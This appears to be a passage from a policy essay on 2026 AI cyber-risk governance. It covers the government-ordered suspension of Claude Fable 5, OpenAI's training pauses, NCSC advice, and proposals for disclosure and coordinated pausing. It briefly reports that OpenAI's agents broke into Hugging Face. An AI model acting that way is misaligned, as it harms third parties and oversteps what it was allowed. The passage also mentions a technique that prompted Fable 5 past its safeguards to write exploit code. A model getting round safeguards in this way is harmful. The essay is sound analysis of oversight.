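On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a few Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and that in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report and on 12 June imposed export controls barring foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

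The government acted within hours. An unnamed source cited in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* said that officials ordered the withdrawal at 1 p.m. The source also said that the government had already tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the formal letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. and gave no details of the danger. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

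The response was probably too severe for the danger. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison. A senior administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

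The order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were using it. The government restored access for more than 100 American companies and agencies on 26 June, then lifted the controls on 30 June. *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that Anthropic had taken steps to address the risks. One step was a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, and CyberScoop expects it to make Fable 5 harder to use for defence. The same article quotes Christopher Padilla, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, on "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

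Suspending a model for a day or two while experts check an alarming report could be sensible, but this suspension lasted almost three weeks. If the finding was as minor as Anthropic's tests suggest, it was a damaging false alarm, and the next official who wants to stop a release may find it harder to persuade colleagues.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Z.ai

OpenAI saw signs of trouble in May and June but paused training only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said society might need time to "harden" against new capabilities.

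By September OpenAI reacted faster, pausing after an alert from its own monitors instead of waiting for a victim. This fits Dahl's finding that warnings work when leaders are receptive, though OpenAI's leaders seem to have become receptive after a disaster, as Admiral Nimitz did.

Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3's parameters in August was much too short for defenders, since the hospitals in the invented case need six months for their repairs. Z.ai might have used the time to add safeguards, but Anthropic later found no meaningful ones in the released model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so any warning has to come from the developer before release.

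### Warnings to everyone who runs a network

The Five Eyes alliance said in June that "the timeline is not years, it is months," in a statement that Martin quotes. The warning was broadly right, since the NCSC saw AI-assisted attacks rise markedly from September. Evidence that anyone acted on it is harder to find. Software makers released patches at record rates over the following months, but that surge had begun in the spring, after Mythos Preview. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced protective measures on 12 October, when attacks were already rising.

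The NCSC's advice of 1 December was more specific. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC told organisations to take systems off the internet unless they need to be there, and to repair the rest within hours instead of days. Organisations should also replace or disconnect old systems that they cannot scan, repair or monitor. The NCSC added that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

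This advice would help against both the crude attacks of the autumn and the more capable ones that AISI's test suggests are coming. The NCSC thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could break into some British company networks, but said the test result did not prove that AI can reliably defeat any well-defended organisation.

The NCSC's advice is difficult for hospitals to carry out. A hospital that takes three months to install a repair can't do it in hours because an agency asks it to, and the advice comes with no money for extra staff. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match the new capability during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. Counting from mid-November, they could do so between mid-March and mid-May. Hospitals that started six months of repairs on 1 December would finish on 1 June, about two to 11 weeks too late. Disconnecting a system is usually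 much quicker than repairing it, which is a good reason to do that first.

### Fixing the response in advance

Thresholds are supposed to stop a company from arguing about its response when a release is close. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model that reaches the High level must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development. But tests often leave it unclear whether a model has reached a threshold, as when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The rule then works only if the company acts as if the model has reached the threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

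A company can also change its own rules. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it publicly discloses the change. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet so that it no longer required protection against some insiders.

Some rule changes are necessary. AISI had an accident partly because it kept a rule about internet access that suited older models. A reasonable compromise would be to let a company tighten its rules at any time, but require it to publish and explain any loosening before it has test results for the next model.

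The Fable 5 dispute showed that nobody had agreed in advance how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since been drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a bypass technique by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it needs and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon researchers' technique would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things.

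A shared scale would have given officials something to check before they ordered the withdrawal, but the companies drafting the scale all sell AI models or access to them. Government testers could score the same technique separately, and officials could treat a large difference between the scores as a reason for a short suspension.

### Getting a finding to someone who can use it

A developer's threshold controls only what the developer does, so hospitals also need somebody to tell them what the developer found. California and New York already require frontier developers to test their models and publish a summary of the results, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposes adding regular risk reports and independent evaluators. California also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. But a model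 can do alarmingly well in a test without causing an incident, and a hospital manager is unlikely to read a technical summary and work out which computers to repair.

A 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities was meant to close this gap. Dual-use capabilities are those that can help both attackers and defenders. The idea comes from software security, where researchers report a flaw privately so that the maker can fix it before it becomes public. Developers and outside researchers would report a dangerous capability to a government coordinator, who would assess it and pass it to a group of agencies already responsible for that kind of danger. Those agencies would then have as much time as possible to prepare before the capability became public.

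In the invented hospital case, the developer's unit could have told the coordinator in February, when it first saw the model break into the simulated hospital, instead of waiting to brief an official on 1 April. The hospitals might have gained more than a month, although an early report would have been based on fewer test runs.

According to the proposal, vague definitions could spoil the scheme. A company that fears punishment for staying silent may report everything and swamp the coordinator, while one that fears legal trouble from reporting may report too little. Betts saw the same problem with rewards and penalties for intelligence analysts.

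The United States has built part of this. The executive order of June 2026 set up a clearinghouse through which agencies share software vulnerabilities. Anthropic has promised to take part, to tell the government about serious ways around its safeguards, and to share its reports on real attackers before publishing them. A clearinghouse for flaws can tell a software supplier what to repair this week, but it is less suited to warning a health ministry that ransomware gangs will probably have a much better model by December. The ministry would need that warning to set a budget.

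A standing government council on AI risk could receive that kind of warning. It would bring together the people who test models, the people who watch attackers and the ministries that pay for repairs. Some of the likely members already work together: the Cabinet Office, AISI, the NCSC and others jointly issued the British measures of October.

A council could also make matters worse, because each member can assume that somebody else will act. The former intelligence officer would advise making one person responsible for each warning. The council might, for example, have 14 days to give that person a budget and a deadline, or to record why it decided to do nothing. Such a rule would have made the FAA's managers answer their red team before September 2001, though the airlines might still not have paid.

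### Amodei's testing and waiting periods

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the law would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test each model for dangers such as hacking and biological misuse. The government could block a model's release or even its internal use, through a defined process meant to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.

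This would fix much of what went wrong with Fable 5, since officials would have to follow a known procedure, though they would still have to make disputed judgements. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks such disputes are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would rather give the government this power than trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

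Amodei also proposes a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a developer may use a much more capable model to help build its successors. This is meant to stop AI systems from improving one another faster than people can follow. The waiting period would not delay a model's sale, so criminals could misuse the model as soon as it went on sale. It would help defenders only by delaying the next model.

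Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that if every improvement from January 2027 on had to wait 60 to 90 days, AI that matches the best human AI researchers would arrive about two months later. The estimate is very uncertain and isn't about hacking, but if hacking ability were delayed by the same amount, the hospitals would gain about two of the six months they need.

Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait. The group expects this to delay the same milestone by about two weeks if the company continues it. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, but the group estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime.

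When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry cannot restrain itself. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, and Karpf replied that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf also pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. The November proposal meets part of this objection by calling for binding law, and Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. But a company that helps write the rules still has a conflict of interest, since it may favour rules it can easily meet.

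Amodei would also keep developers legally liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the new law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. Liability could help turn warnings into action, because a developer that ignored its own unit's findings would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care. But it might also make managers reluctant to let the unit put its worst findings in writing, so a law would also need to require the unit to record them.

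None of this is likely to become law soon. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan, however, thought Republicans might cooperate on safety.

### When other developers carry on

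Developers face what Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma. They might all be safer if everyone slowed down, but each gains by continuing, whatever the others do. Restricting one company's model may therefore achieve little, apart from causing its customers to move to a rival.

The record of Mythos Preview partly supports this objection. About three weeks after Anthropic restricted the model, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which came close to an early version of it. But GPT-5.5 had safeguards, which make misuse harder even if they don't prevent it. GLM-5.3, which had none, arrived about 20 weeks after the restriction began. The restriction therefore probably gained defenders somewhere between three and 20 weeks. That was enough time for software makers to repair thousands of flaws, though not for hospitals that update slowly to install all the repairs.

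*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the American government, besides restricting Anthropic, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. Asking rival companies to hold back reduces the advantage any one of them would gain by carrying on, but companies can refuse a request more easily than an order.

*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its work and other developers are told the result. They pause related work too, and everyone resumes only after putting adequate precautions in place. Versions of the scheme range from voluntary pauses backed by public pressure to pauses required by law. The scheme removes much of the penalty for reporting a dangerous result, because the developer no longer pauses alone. However, rivals that agree to pause together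 may break competition law, and a company that is behind would benefit if the leader's model failed.

It also works only for developers that take part, and neither an American law nor an agreement among American companies would bind Z.ai. Amodei wants to protect the American lead by restricting chip exports to China and guarding models against theft, so that American companies can slow down without falling behind. Lifland thinks the lead is far too short for that. Lifland's group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, which Amodei considers infeasible and undesirable. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could carry a warning to Beijing within minutes but would not commit either government to act on it.
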